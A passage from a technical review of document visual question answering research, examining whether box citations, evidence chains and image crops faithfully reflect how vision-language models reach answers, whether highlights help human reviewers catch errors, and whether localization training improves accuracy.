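In *Chain of Evidence*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to write chains of boxes directly on screenshots. For each step, the model gives a screenshot number, one or more boxes and a short sub-question. For example, to check whether two films' directors share a nationality, it would box each director's name on the film's page and then each nationality on the director's page.

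The system was tested on SlideVQA, a set of questions about slide decks, and Wiki-CoE, a new set of 70,418 questions about Wikipedia pages. Chain accuracy requires the right pages in the right order, and region accuracy also requires a correct box. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Answer, Wiki-CoE | Answer, SlideVQA | Chain, Wiki-CoE | Chain, SlideVQA | Region, Wiki-CoE | Region, SlideVQA |
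|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Evidence, 8B | 82.3 | 58.8 | 94.4 | 87.5 | 80.4 | 61.0 |
| Chain of Evidence, 4B | 78.6 | 52.3 | 89.7 | 77.1 | 71.1 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5 | 81.2 | 58.5 | 68.1 | 55.4 | 31.7 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 78.6 | 58.3 | 66.9 | 51.2 | 7.4 | 6.8 |

GPT-5 and the trained 8B model answered almost equally well, but their evidence was very different. GPT-5's answer accuracy is so much higher than its region accuracy that at least 61 percent of its correct answers on Wiki-CoE, and at least 42 percent on SlideVQA, must have had a wrong page or box in the chain. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the minimums are 91 percent on Wiki-CoE and 88 percent on SlideVQA, though a mismatch in coordinate format may have contributed to its very low region scores.

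The region scores are more lenient than those on CiteVQA. A box passes if its IoU with the gold region is at least 0.3, or if its centre lies inside that region. A box of the right size can be shifted sideways by just over half its width and still pass. The centre rule sensibly accepts a box around one row of a gold table, but it also accepts a box around the whole page if the gold region covers the page's centre.

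Finding the right pages was also easier than it would be in practice. Each question came with five screenshots that always included the gold pages. On Wiki-CoE, the others were sampled from the general pool of screenshots, so many were probably about unrelated subjects. About a quarter of the questions need four steps. If those steps use four different pages, only one of the five screenshots is irrelevant, and the main difficulty is putting the pages in order.

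The chains are most revealing on questions that need an inference from logical rules, which make up about 2 percent of Wiki-CoE. The 8B model chose the right pages for 99.5 percent of these questions, but its region accuracy was 38.4 percent and its answer accuracy 30.5 percent, so the problem arose after page selection. The gold regions always mark visible sentences, which doesn't fit the explanation Liu, Cui and colleagues suggest, that the model struggles to draw a box around reasoning that isn't written on the page. The model may have marked a different sentence, or a copy of the fact in the summary box that many Wikipedia pages have.

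Liu, Cui and colleagues call these boxes a "visual audit trail" and take one example as proof that the model identified the right people without inventing connections. The example lets readers check the facts, but they can't know whether the answer depended on the boxed regions without hiding or changing those regions.

### Changing the trace itself

Some models add image crops to their reasoning. The model selects a box, a tool returns an enlarged crop of that area, and the crop is added to the reasoning trace before the model continues. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the final answer depended on these crops or on the accompanying text.

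They changed one part of the trace at a time and had the model answer again. To change the text, they had GPT-4o insert a mistake that favoured a wrong answer option, such as the wrong colour for an object. To change the picture, they replaced the crop with one from elsewhere in the image that barely overlapped the original. The tests used V* and a similar benchmark, HR-Bench, so most of the tests didn't involve documents. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

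| Model | V*: text changed | V*: crop changed | HR-Bench 8K: text changed | HR-Bench 8K: crop changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.09 | −1.05 | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.20 | −1.64 | −3.16 | −0.55 |
| Trained for sufficient crops | −17.80 | −3.66 | −16.88 | −1.66 |

For DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, replacing the crop had no statistically significant effect on average accuracy, while changing the text always did. Many of the original crops were also poor evidence. DeepEyes answered 89 percent of the V* questions correctly, but GPT-4o could answer only 59 percent from the crops alone. GPT-4o's judgements agreed with those of human annotators about 90 percent of the time.

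Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence in their traces. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the two changes aren't equally strong. The altered text strongly suggests a wrong answer, while a misplaced crop only fails to help, and the model still has the full image.

More importantly, the text stayed fixed when the crop changed. If a model had written "the cart is green" after looking at the original crop, it could still answer from that sentence after the replacement, so the original crop might have determined the answer through the text. A better test would replace the crop and have the model regenerate all the later text.

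This also explains why the result doesn't contradict DocTrace's. Masking a cited block removes the evidence from the page the model sees, whereas replacing a crop removes only an extra view of something still visible in the original image.

Liu, Pan and colleagues then trained a model with an additional reward for crops from which another model could answer the question. Smaller crops received a higher reward because otherwise the crops grew, sometimes to the entire image. On V*, 75.9 percent of the model's traces had sufficient crops, compared with 41.0 percent for Pixel-Reasoner. The effect of replacing the crop also grew but remained about a fifth as large as the effect of changing the text. Across models, more faithful traces were not consistently more accurate.

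### How far a trace can be trusted

The best argument for evidence chains is that they give auditors something to test, even if they are an incomplete record of the model's computation. DocTrace's stages made it possible to trace many errors to missing pages, and its citations could be masked. The boxes in *Look as You Think* allow similar tests. A company that processes thousands of invoices could use such records to find out whether its system tends to select the wrong page or add up the wrong figures.

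The argument against evidence chains is that they can look like explanations without being explanations. Models learn to write them from examples and rewards that can favour a convincing format over an accurate account. A long chain also takes more time to check than a box. Readers who therefore check only whether it looks coherent may accept an error they would have caught by reading the page.

A stricter design makes the answer depend on the box. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExVQA, which first marks relevant parts of the page and then predicts a box around the answer. Software crops the page to that box, and the model has to answer from the crop alone, so it can't take the answer from another part of the page, although it may still guess.

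The guarantee lowers accuracy. On DocVQA, CoExVQA had an ANLS of 0.43, compared with 0.77 for the underlying model with the full page. With the gold box it reached 0.87, so most of the loss came from poorly predicted boxes. On a larger dataset, PFL-DocVQA, the loss was smaller, with 0.78 against 0.92. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the predicted boxes were on average almost 20 times as large as the gold boxes.

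For most current systems, it seems reasonable to use an evidence chain as a list of places to check, and to treat it as a record of the model's reasoning only where tests like masking support doing so.

### Whether highlights help people catch wrong answers

All of this assumes that people notice errors when they look at the evidence. Indrehus and colleagues ran the closest test of this on document pages. Their 17 participants could reliably tell CoExVQA's correct answers from its wrong ones and could often work out the right answer from the explanation alone. This is encouraging, but the study was small, and CoExVQA's boxes are tied to its answers in a way that ordinary citations are not. No published study appears to have measured whether boxes from a general-purpose VLM help people catch its wrong answers about documents.

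Studies of highlighted text have had mixed results. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) asked 63 students to judge answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Some students saw highlights linking facts in the answer to the same facts in the question. In *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024), 20 people answered questions about medical notes using AI summaries that contained errors. When the links were on, pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. In *eTracer* (2026), 30 people decided whether to accept sentences that some of the source text contradicted.

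| Task | What the highlights marked | Correct without highlights | Correct with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging wrong answers | Facts shared by question and answer | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Medical notes with faulty summaries | Source passage for each phrase | 12.5% | 70% |
| Sentences with conflicting evidence | Supporting sentences only | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Sentences with conflicting evidence | Supporting and contradicting sentences | 27.9% | 51.9% |

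The difference seems to depend on whether the highlight leads the reader to text that conflicts with the answer. In the medical notes, a faulty phrase often linked to the passage that contradicted it. Those links came from a separate series of prompts and didn't necessarily reflect how the model had written the summary, so even an unfaithful citation can help a reader catch an error. Highlights that mark only agreement may make an answer look verified. The small drop in *eTracer* could be chance, but supporting highlights clearly didn't produce a large improvement there.

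A box on an invoice could help the reader catch some errors but not others. If the model misreads the total as €9,180.00 and boxes the right row, the reader sees €4,180.00 there and catches the mistake. If the model gives the subtotal and boxes it, the figures match, and the reader has to notice that the box is on the wrong line. Errors of the second kind may be common. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), 60 to 65 percent of users' mistakes involved a plausible response and explanation that didn't answer the question.

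Highlights can still be worthwhile if the model is usually right. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, highlights cut the average checking time from 62 to 47 seconds and raised readers' accuracy on correct answers from 78.8 to 84.5 percent, but they also raised the share of wrong answers that readers accepted from 28 to 45 percent. At these rates, highlights improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75 percent of the time. Even then, accepting 45 percent of wrong answers may be unacceptable for medical doses or contract terms.

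In an older study of photographs, *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) asked 90 participants to predict whether a system would answer correctly. People who saw explanations such as attention maps and boxes did predict its failures better. However, they made their predictions before seeing the system's answer, so a plausible wrong answer couldn't mislead them.

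Warnings about the quality of an explanation might reduce the risk. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), people judged VLM answers more accurately when explanations came with quality scores, especially scores described in words. A document system could similarly warn readers when hiding the cited region did not change its answer, although they would need to know that this can also happen when the same information appears elsewhere in the document.

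A study of document boxes should count the errors reviewers miss as well as those they correct. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes recording both, along with correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change and ambiguous cases they pass to someone else. Comparing these counts with and without boxes, on the same pages and answers, would show whether the boxes help reviewers or only reassure them.

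## Experiments on whether better localization improves answers

A citation that helps a reader check an answer might also help the model get the answer right. This idea combines three claims that need different evidence: accurate boxes and accurate answers tend to occur together, models answer better when the evidence is easier to find, and training a model to draw boxes improves its answers. Experiments support the second claim fairly well. The only study described here that compares training with and without boxes found no clear benefit for answers.

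### When accurate boxes accompany accurate answers

Ma and colleagues plotted answer grades on CiteVQA against evidence quality, measured as the higher of recall and the relevance grade. Answer grades tended to rise with evidence quality, but only above about 30 points out of 100. They rightly call this only a hint that finding the right evidence helps a model answer.

Differences in question difficulty could produce the same trend. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of the answers and 80 percent of the boxes right on 100 easy questions, and 50 percent of the answers and 20 percent of the boxes right on 100 hard ones. Suppose also that within each group, an answer is equally likely to be correct whether the box is right or wrong. Over the whole test, 82 percent of the responses with a correct box would still have a correct answer, compared with 58 percent of those with a wrong box. The 24-point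 gap arises only because the model does better on both answers and boxes when the questions are easy.

The scoring may add to the trend. The relevance judge receives the model's answer and the reference answer along with the crops, so a wrong answer may lower the evidence grade even if the region is right.

On DocAttriBench's single-page questions, Qwen3-VL-32B's correct answers were barely more likely than its wrong answers to come with a correct box. These questions require no search through a long document, so they probably vary less in how hard the evidence is to find. A fairer test on CiteVQA would be to ask the model each question many times and compare, within each question, its accuracy when it cited the right region with its accuracy when it didn't, which would hold difficulty constant.

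### Giving the model less to search

Ma and colleagues tested whether making evidence easier to locate improves answers. For questions about a single document, they gave four models only the pages with gold evidence. For questions that came with several documents but had evidence in just one, they gave the models only that document. The table shows average answer grades out of 100.

| Model | Whole document | Gold pages only | Several documents | Gold document only |
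|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 79.3 | 84.6 | 73.1 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.3 | 79.9 | 67.6 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.2 | 75.2 | 58.4 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.0 | 71.1 | 53.3 | 66.7 |

Providing the gold pages added 2.0 to 5.3 points, and providing the gold document added 5.0 to 13.4. With the other documents removed, Qwen3-VL-8B did about as well as on ordinary single-document questions. But even with only the gold pages, the grades stayed between 71 and 85, so many errors must come from finding the evidence within the page, reading it or reasoning about it.

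Removing pages also removes distractors. If a question asks for this year's revenue and the report has a similar table for last year, a model may find both tables and use the wrong one. Deleting last year's page prevents that mistake without making the model better at finding evidence. A shorter input may also be easier to process, whatever it contains. A cleaner experiment would leave every page in place and tell the model which ones are relevant. Ma and colleagues also report only the answer grades for these tests, so it is unknown whether the models cited better regions when they had fewer pages.

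*SciEGQA*, the current version of BBox-DocVQA, extends the test from pages to regions. It has 1,623 questions about 80 scientific papers, each answerable from its gold regions alone. Twelve models answered from the whole paper, from the gold pages and from crops of the gold regions. Giving the models the gold pages instead of the whole paper raised accuracy by 12 to 57 points. Giving them the crops instead of the pages raised it by another 1 to 16 points, and by less than 8 for every model except InternVL3-38B. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the models the right pages, before they had any help locating the region.

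The largest gains from the gold pages are suspicious. Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 9.3 percent of questions correctly from whole papers, which average 24 pages, although it had an answer grade of 67 on CiteVQA's longer documents. Some models may have had technical trouble with so many high-resolution images. GPT-5.2 did not have such unexpectedly low accuracy on whole papers, and its accuracy rose from 65.4 percent with the paper to 81.4 percent with the pages and 85.2 percent with the crops.

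Crops help only if they contain the evidence. In another *SciEGQA* test, each model drew boxes on the gold pages, and Qwen3.5-27B answered from the resulting crops. When Qwen3.5-27B drew the boxes itself, its accuracy was 51.3 percent, compared with 69.7 percent from the uncropped pages and 77.0 percent from the gold regions. Using its own crops instead of the full pages lowered its accuracy by 18 points, the same kind of loss that CoExVQA had.

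Ma and colleagues also made localization harder, by shrinking the page images for Qwen3-VL-235B.

| Pixels per page | Recall | Relevance grade | Answer grade | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.3 | 35.3 | 72.3 | 22.5 |
| Half | 4.2 | 23.6 | 66.8 | 11.8 |
| A quarter | 1.6 | 17.2 | 53.5 | 5.3 |

The first halving lowered recall much more than the answer grade. The second lowered recall by a similar proportion, while the answer grade fell by 13.3 points. If answers depended closely on the ability to write correct boxes, the first halving should have lowered the grade more. The larger drop at a quarter of the pixels probably occurred because small print became illegible. This result comes from one model whose boxes were poor to begin with, so it may not hold for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cites most of the crucial evidence correctly.

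### Training on answers with and without boxes

An experiment on whether box training improves answers needs a control model trained on the same questions and answers without the boxes, because any improvement could otherwise come from practice at answering. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, who developed VISA, included such a control.

The main dataset, Wiki-VISA, was built from Natural Questions and has 87,000 training questions and 3,000 test questions. Software rendered each Wikipedia page as a tall screenshot and drew a box around the part that Natural Questions lists as the long answer, such as a paragraph or table. Paper-VISA has 100,000 training questions and 2,160 test questions. For each one, Qwen2-VL-72B wrote a question and a short answer about an element selected from a page of a biomedical paper.

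Without training on either dataset, Qwen2-VL-72B drew a correct box for 1.5 percent of the questions on each, and it answered 60.4 percent correctly on Wiki-VISA and 43.1 percent on Paper-VISA. A 7-billion-parameter model trained separately for each dataset drew a correct box for 54.2 percent of the questions on Wiki-VISA and 68.2 percent on Paper-VISA, and it answered 65.2 and 43.8 percent correctly. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer or was part of it, and the two differed in length by at most 20 characters. Training made the boxes much more accurate, but its effect on the answers can't be determined from this comparison, because Qwen2-VL-72B was ten times as large as the trained model and had no practice in giving short answers.

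The control is more informative. The table compares four versions of the 7B model, all trained on Wiki-VISA and given only the page containing the evidence. With random cropping, the training images showed varying parts of the page around the gold box. All figures are percentages.

| Training target | Box, Wiki-VISA | Answer, Wiki-VISA | Box, Paper-VISA | Answer, Paper-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
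| Answer only | – | 67.6 | – | 35.2 |
| Answer and box | 54.2 | 65.2 | 27.8 | 36.2 |
| Answer and box, no random cropping | 58.8 | 65.6 | 1.7 | 36.9 |
| Answer and box, coordinates from 0 to 1 | 56.4 | 64.4 | 0.1 | 37.2 |

On Wiki-VISA, the three models that learned to draw boxes scored 2.0 to 3.2 points lower on answers than the one that learned only to answer. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues describe the two kinds of training as about equally effective for answers. That is fair, because each score is based on 3,000 questions and has a sampling error of almost 2 points in either direction, and all three comparisons use the same control run. A small loss or no effect is possible, but a large benefit is very unlikely.

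After box training, the models answered slightly better on Paper-VISA, which none of them had trained on. Better localization can't explain the improvement, because the two models with the best answers drew almost no correct boxes, and the model that got 27.8 percent of its boxes right gave slightly worse answers than they did.

Adding 60,000 examples from other web pages to the Wiki-VISA training set also improved localization more than answers. The box score rose from 54.2 to 58.2 percent, while the answer score rose from 65.2 to 65.3. On passages below the first screen, the box score rose by 11.6 points and the answer score by 1.1.

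Ma, Zhuang and colleagues inspected 50 errors and found that the box was around the wrong part of the document in 43 and slightly misplaced or the wrong size in only 4. This suggests that the trained models had usually missed the evidence in these cases, rather than finding it and drawing the box badly, so better localization could still improve their answers. However, the boxes may misrepresent what the model read.

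De Grandis and colleagues' fine-tuning on DocAttriBench, which had no answer-only control, likewise improved the boxes greatly and barely changed the answers.

*SciEGQA* also reports gains from fine-tuning on 30,780 questions that models generated from 3,671 papers. Qwen3-VL-8B's mean IoU rose from 21.4 to 38.7 percent, and the accuracy of the fixed model answering from its crops rose from 32.0 to 50.0 percent. GLM-4.6V-Flash improved by similar amounts. These results show that better boxes help a separate model answer questions when it is given only those crops.

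*SciEGQA* trained separate versions of a model for drawing boxes and for answering, and none for both, so it doesn't show whether learning to draw boxes improves a model's own answers. Training on answers raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 60.5 to 69.4 percent on gold pages and from 65.9 to 76.9 percent on crops of the gold regions. The second gain can't come from better localization, since the crops already isolate the evidence.

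### Rewards that tie regions to answers

Training a model on gold answers and gold boxes teaches it to produce both, but does not force one to depend on the other. *Look as You Think* tries to connect them through evidence chains, in which the model boxes its evidence as it reasons, then gives the answer with one of those boxes as the final citation. Steps that only calculate or conclude need no box.

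The training, also called Look As You Think (LAT), has two stages. Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote example chains for 1,000 questions from each training dataset. People corrected the boxes, and about 30 percent of the examples remained after filtering. Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned the format from these. It then went through reinforcement learning on 5 percent of the VISA training questions, with separate rewards for the answer, the final box, the format and the steps. The answer reward $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the average of an exact-match score and the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. The reward for the steps is

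$$R_{\text{step}}=\frac{\mathbb{1}[S\ge\tau]+\mathbb{1}[I\le\delta]}{2}\cdot\mathbb{1}[R_{\text{acc}}\ge\epsilon]$$

Each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An embedding model compares the text of each step with a crop of its box, and *S* is the lowest similarity in the chain. The reward limits *I*, the largest IoU between any two boxes, because the model could otherwise repeat one large box at every step. The threshold τ is 0.3, and the last factor makes the whole reward 0 if the answer isn't good enough.

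For the invoice without a printed total, a model earns the full step reward of 1 if it boxes the subtotal and the tax, describes both correctly and adds them correctly. If it adds them incorrectly, it earns 0 for the same two boxes. This reward favours chains that end in a correct answer, but it doesn't establish that the answer came from the chain. A model that had already produced the total in some other way could earn the same reward by finding two boxes that fit its text. The reward for the final box doesn't depend on the answer.

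On Wiki-VISA with one image, LAT raised the answer score to 73.6 percent and the box score to 53.7 percent. The answer gain ranges from 4 to 13 points, depending on the baseline. The untrained model scored 60.4 percent when it had to write a chain, 67.7 percent when it only had to answer, and 69.4 percent when it gave an answer and a box without reasoning. *Look as You Think* reports an average gain of 8.2 points over the prompt for an answer and a box, across both VISA datasets with one image and with three.

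The main experiments don't include a model trained with reinforcement learning on answers alone, so the closest substitutes are tests that leave out some of the rewards. The table gives results on Wiki-VISA in percent. The step score is the share of chains that pass the test used for the step reward, so models trained on that reward have an advantage on this score.

| Version | Answer, 1 image | Final box, 1 image | Steps, 1 image | Answer, 3 images | Final box, 3 images | Steps, 3 images |
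|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, writing a chain | 60.4 | 2.2 | 13.9 | 54.9 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| After the example chains | 67.1 | 25.6 | 32.8 | 59.4 | 27.8 | 44.0 |
| All rewards | 73.6 | 53.7 | 64.6 | 64.5 | 38.0 | 71.8 |
| No step reward | 73.1 | 49.8 | 43.8 | 61.8 | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| No separate answer or final-box reward | 72.7 | 30.4 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 31.8 | 67.1 |
| Same, with step reward not tied to the answer | 67.0 | 28.9 | 56.0 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 81.7 |

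Training on the example chains raised the one-image answer score to 67.1 percent, which only made up for what the untrained model lost when it had to write a chain. Reinforcement learning then added 6.5 points. Very little of that gain came from the step reward, since removing it lowered the score by 0.5 points. With three images, removing it lowered the score by 2.7 points, so grounding the steps may help somewhat when the model has to choose between pages. However, each version was trained only once, which is weak evidence for a difference that small.

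Removing the separate rewards for the answer and the final box lowered the one-image box score by 23 points but the answer score by only 0.9. In that version, the step reward still depended on the answer. Removing that link as well lowered the three-image answer score from 59.0 to 31.7 percent but raised the step score to 81.7, the highest in the table. A model can evidently learn to write steps that match their boxes very well while answering much worse. Improvements in answers seem to require a reward for correct answers, and the regions add little to it.

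A transfer test gave a similar result. After LAT training on Paper-VISA, the model's box score on Wiki-VISA rose from close to zero to 35.6 percent, but its answer score was 67.7 percent, the same as the untrained model's when it gave only answers. In the same test with three images, the trained model's answer score was 57.3 percent, about 3 points above the untrained model's.

*Look as You Think* also compares LAT with ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of data, where the fine-tuning examples include answers and boxes but no chains. LAT did better, including in the transfer tests. But the two differ in training method as well as in the use of chains, so the comparison doesn't show which difference improved the answers.

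### Training models to decline without evidence

A more direct way to make answers depend on a region is to penalize the model for answering when the region is missing. *DeFacto* does this with about 100,000 images, a mixture of photographs, charts and documents. A language model lists what the question refers to, and detectors and text recognition find the matching regions. Each question then has three versions:

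- **Original image:** the model should mark the evidence and answer.
- **Evidence masked:** it should reply "unknown".
- **Other regions masked:** it should still answer.

During reinforcement learning, the model receives a penalty for any concrete answer to an image with masked evidence, and a larger penalty if the answer is correct. This makes sense if the mask has removed the fact. But if the detectors miss the summary line on the three-page invoice, training penalizes the model for correctly reading a copy of the fact that is still visible.

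*DeFacto* raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on every document benchmark in the paper. The gains included 2.0 points on DocVQA, 7.7 on ChartQA and 17.7 on DeepForm, a set of forms. The training data came partly from DocVQA and ChartQA, so part of the improvement on those two may simply come from training on similar examples.

The next table separates the parts of the training. The last two columns come from 1,500 questions about documents and other images, for which people marked the evidence. Mean average precision (mAP) gives credit for a box only if the answer is also correct.

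| Version | DocVQA accuracy | Accuracy, 1,500 questions | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 92.0 | 52.5 | 0.7 |
| Fine-tuned on original images | 51.9 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned with masked images added | 84.3 | 57.0 | 2.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer and format rewards | 85.4 | 56.8 | 20.9 |
| Full method | 94.0 | 60.8 | 35.5 |

Training on masked images adds 32 points on DocVQA only because fine-tuning on the original images had cut the score from 92.0 to 51.9 percent. The full method scored 2 points higher than the untrained model. The version with only answer and format rewards is the closest to an answer-only control, although it had already trained on masked images. It raised mAP by 18 points over the fine-tuned model without improving accuracy. The full method added the region reward and the rewards for declining together, so the experiment can't show which of them produced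 the final gain in accuracy.

There is better evidence that the training changed the model's behaviour when visual evidence was missing. When the human-marked regions were masked, the model declined to answer 64.1 percent of the questions, compared with 46.1 percent for GRIT and 33.1 percent for DeepEyes, two other models trained to reason with image regions. When the image was replaced with an unrelated one, it declined 61.4 percent. *DeFacto* presents this as confirmation that the model's correct answers depend on the visual evidence. That claim is too strong, because the model still answered more than a third of the questions about an unrelated image. The paper also gives no refusal rate for the untrained model, so the effect of training on refusals is uncertain.

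### Better answers with less use of the document

Training can even improve answers while making them depend less on the evidence. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, using scientific papers supplied as text. They used on-policy distillation, in which a student model (here Qwen3-4B) writes a response and a larger teacher model (here a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model) gives its probabilities for every next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

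To test dependence, they edited the one fact that determined the answer, changed any other mentions of it to match, and asked the question again. They call it evidence bypass when a model that answered correctly from the original paper gives the same answer for the edited one. The figures below are percentages for QASPER, a set of questions about research papers.

| Training | Correct, original | Correct, edited | Bypass | Supported claims |
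|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 69.8 |
| Answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 67.5 |
| Teacher's written reasoning | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 64.2 |
| Standard distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| Distillation, teacher shown the key passage | 60.6 | 52.6 | 14.8 | 76.0 |
| Distillation on paired documents | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 | 65.4 |

Standard distillation raised accuracy on the original papers by 3.4 points and lowered it on the edited ones by 5.3 points. The bypass rate is a share of each model's own correct answers, so the two rates are calculated over different sets of questions. As a share of all questions, bypass rose from about 10 to 19 percent. When Xu and colleagues deleted the evidence, the trained model declined to answer in 14.4 percent of cases, down from 22.0 percent. Results on a second dataset, PeerQA, went in the same direction.

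Bypass rose by about 5 points on questions where the untrained student, without seeing the paper, had the weakest preference for the original answer, and by about 20 points where that preference was strongest. Distillation may therefore have made the student rely more on the answers it already preferred. A control trained only on answers had the same problem to a much smaller degree. The study has no region citations, so it can't show whether they would have prevented the bypass.

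One result does support directing a model to the evidence during training. When the teacher, but not the student, received the passage that determined the answer, the student's accuracy rose to 60.6 percent and bypass fell below the untrained rate. The student never had to cite anything. A teacher that sees that passage probably also makes fewer mistakes, so the student may have benefited from better answers as well as from a better example of using the document. A teacher given only the correct answer would have been a useful control.

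That method requires someone to annotate the passages. Xu and colleagues' alternative trains on each question twice, with two documents that support different answers. It adds a penalty unless the student prefers each document's own answer by a margin *m*:

$$L_{\text{pair}}=\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}}\max\left(0,\;m-s(a^b\mid D^b)+s(a^{1-b}\mid D^b)\right)$$

Here $a^b$ is the answer that document $D^b$ supports, $a^{1-b}$ is the other document's answer, and *s* is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. If the supported answer scores −0.5, the other answer scores −0.6, and the margin is 0.2, that document contributes a penalty of 0.1. Adding this penalty kept most of distillation's gain on original papers and recovered about two thirds of the loss on edited ones. The bypass rate remained higher than the untrained model's.

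### Finding evidence and reporting where it is

The gold-page experiments and the box-training experiments probably measure different abilities. To answer from the document, a model has to find the evidence, which is easier with fewer pages, but it doesn't have to report the location correctly. When Liu and colleagues asked for quotes instead of boxes, the same models identified far more of the crucial evidence, with little change in their answers. Asking for quotes presumably helped the models report evidence they had already read.

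This explains how fine-tuning could raise VISA's box scores from almost nothing to more than 50 percent without improving its answers. Much of the training may have taught the model to use the benchmark's box format and scale for locations it could already find. But the quote experiment compared models without training them, so it can't rule out that another form of box training would also teach a model to search better. LAT's small gains with three images are the best evidence for that possibility.

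Higher answer scores after training are also weak evidence that the citations are faithful. Khan and Bhuyan found that search agents trained for correct answers did not cite text more faithfully than the original model. VISA and *Look as You Think* report no test that hides or edits the regions their trained models cite, and *DeFacto* masks regions that people marked rather than those the model chose.

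For a company whose system gives wrong answers about long documents, improving page selection is therefore a more promising first step than training the model to draw boxes. Box training is still worthwhile if reviewers need to check the answers, because it can make the citations far more accurate while reducing answer accuracy little or not at all.
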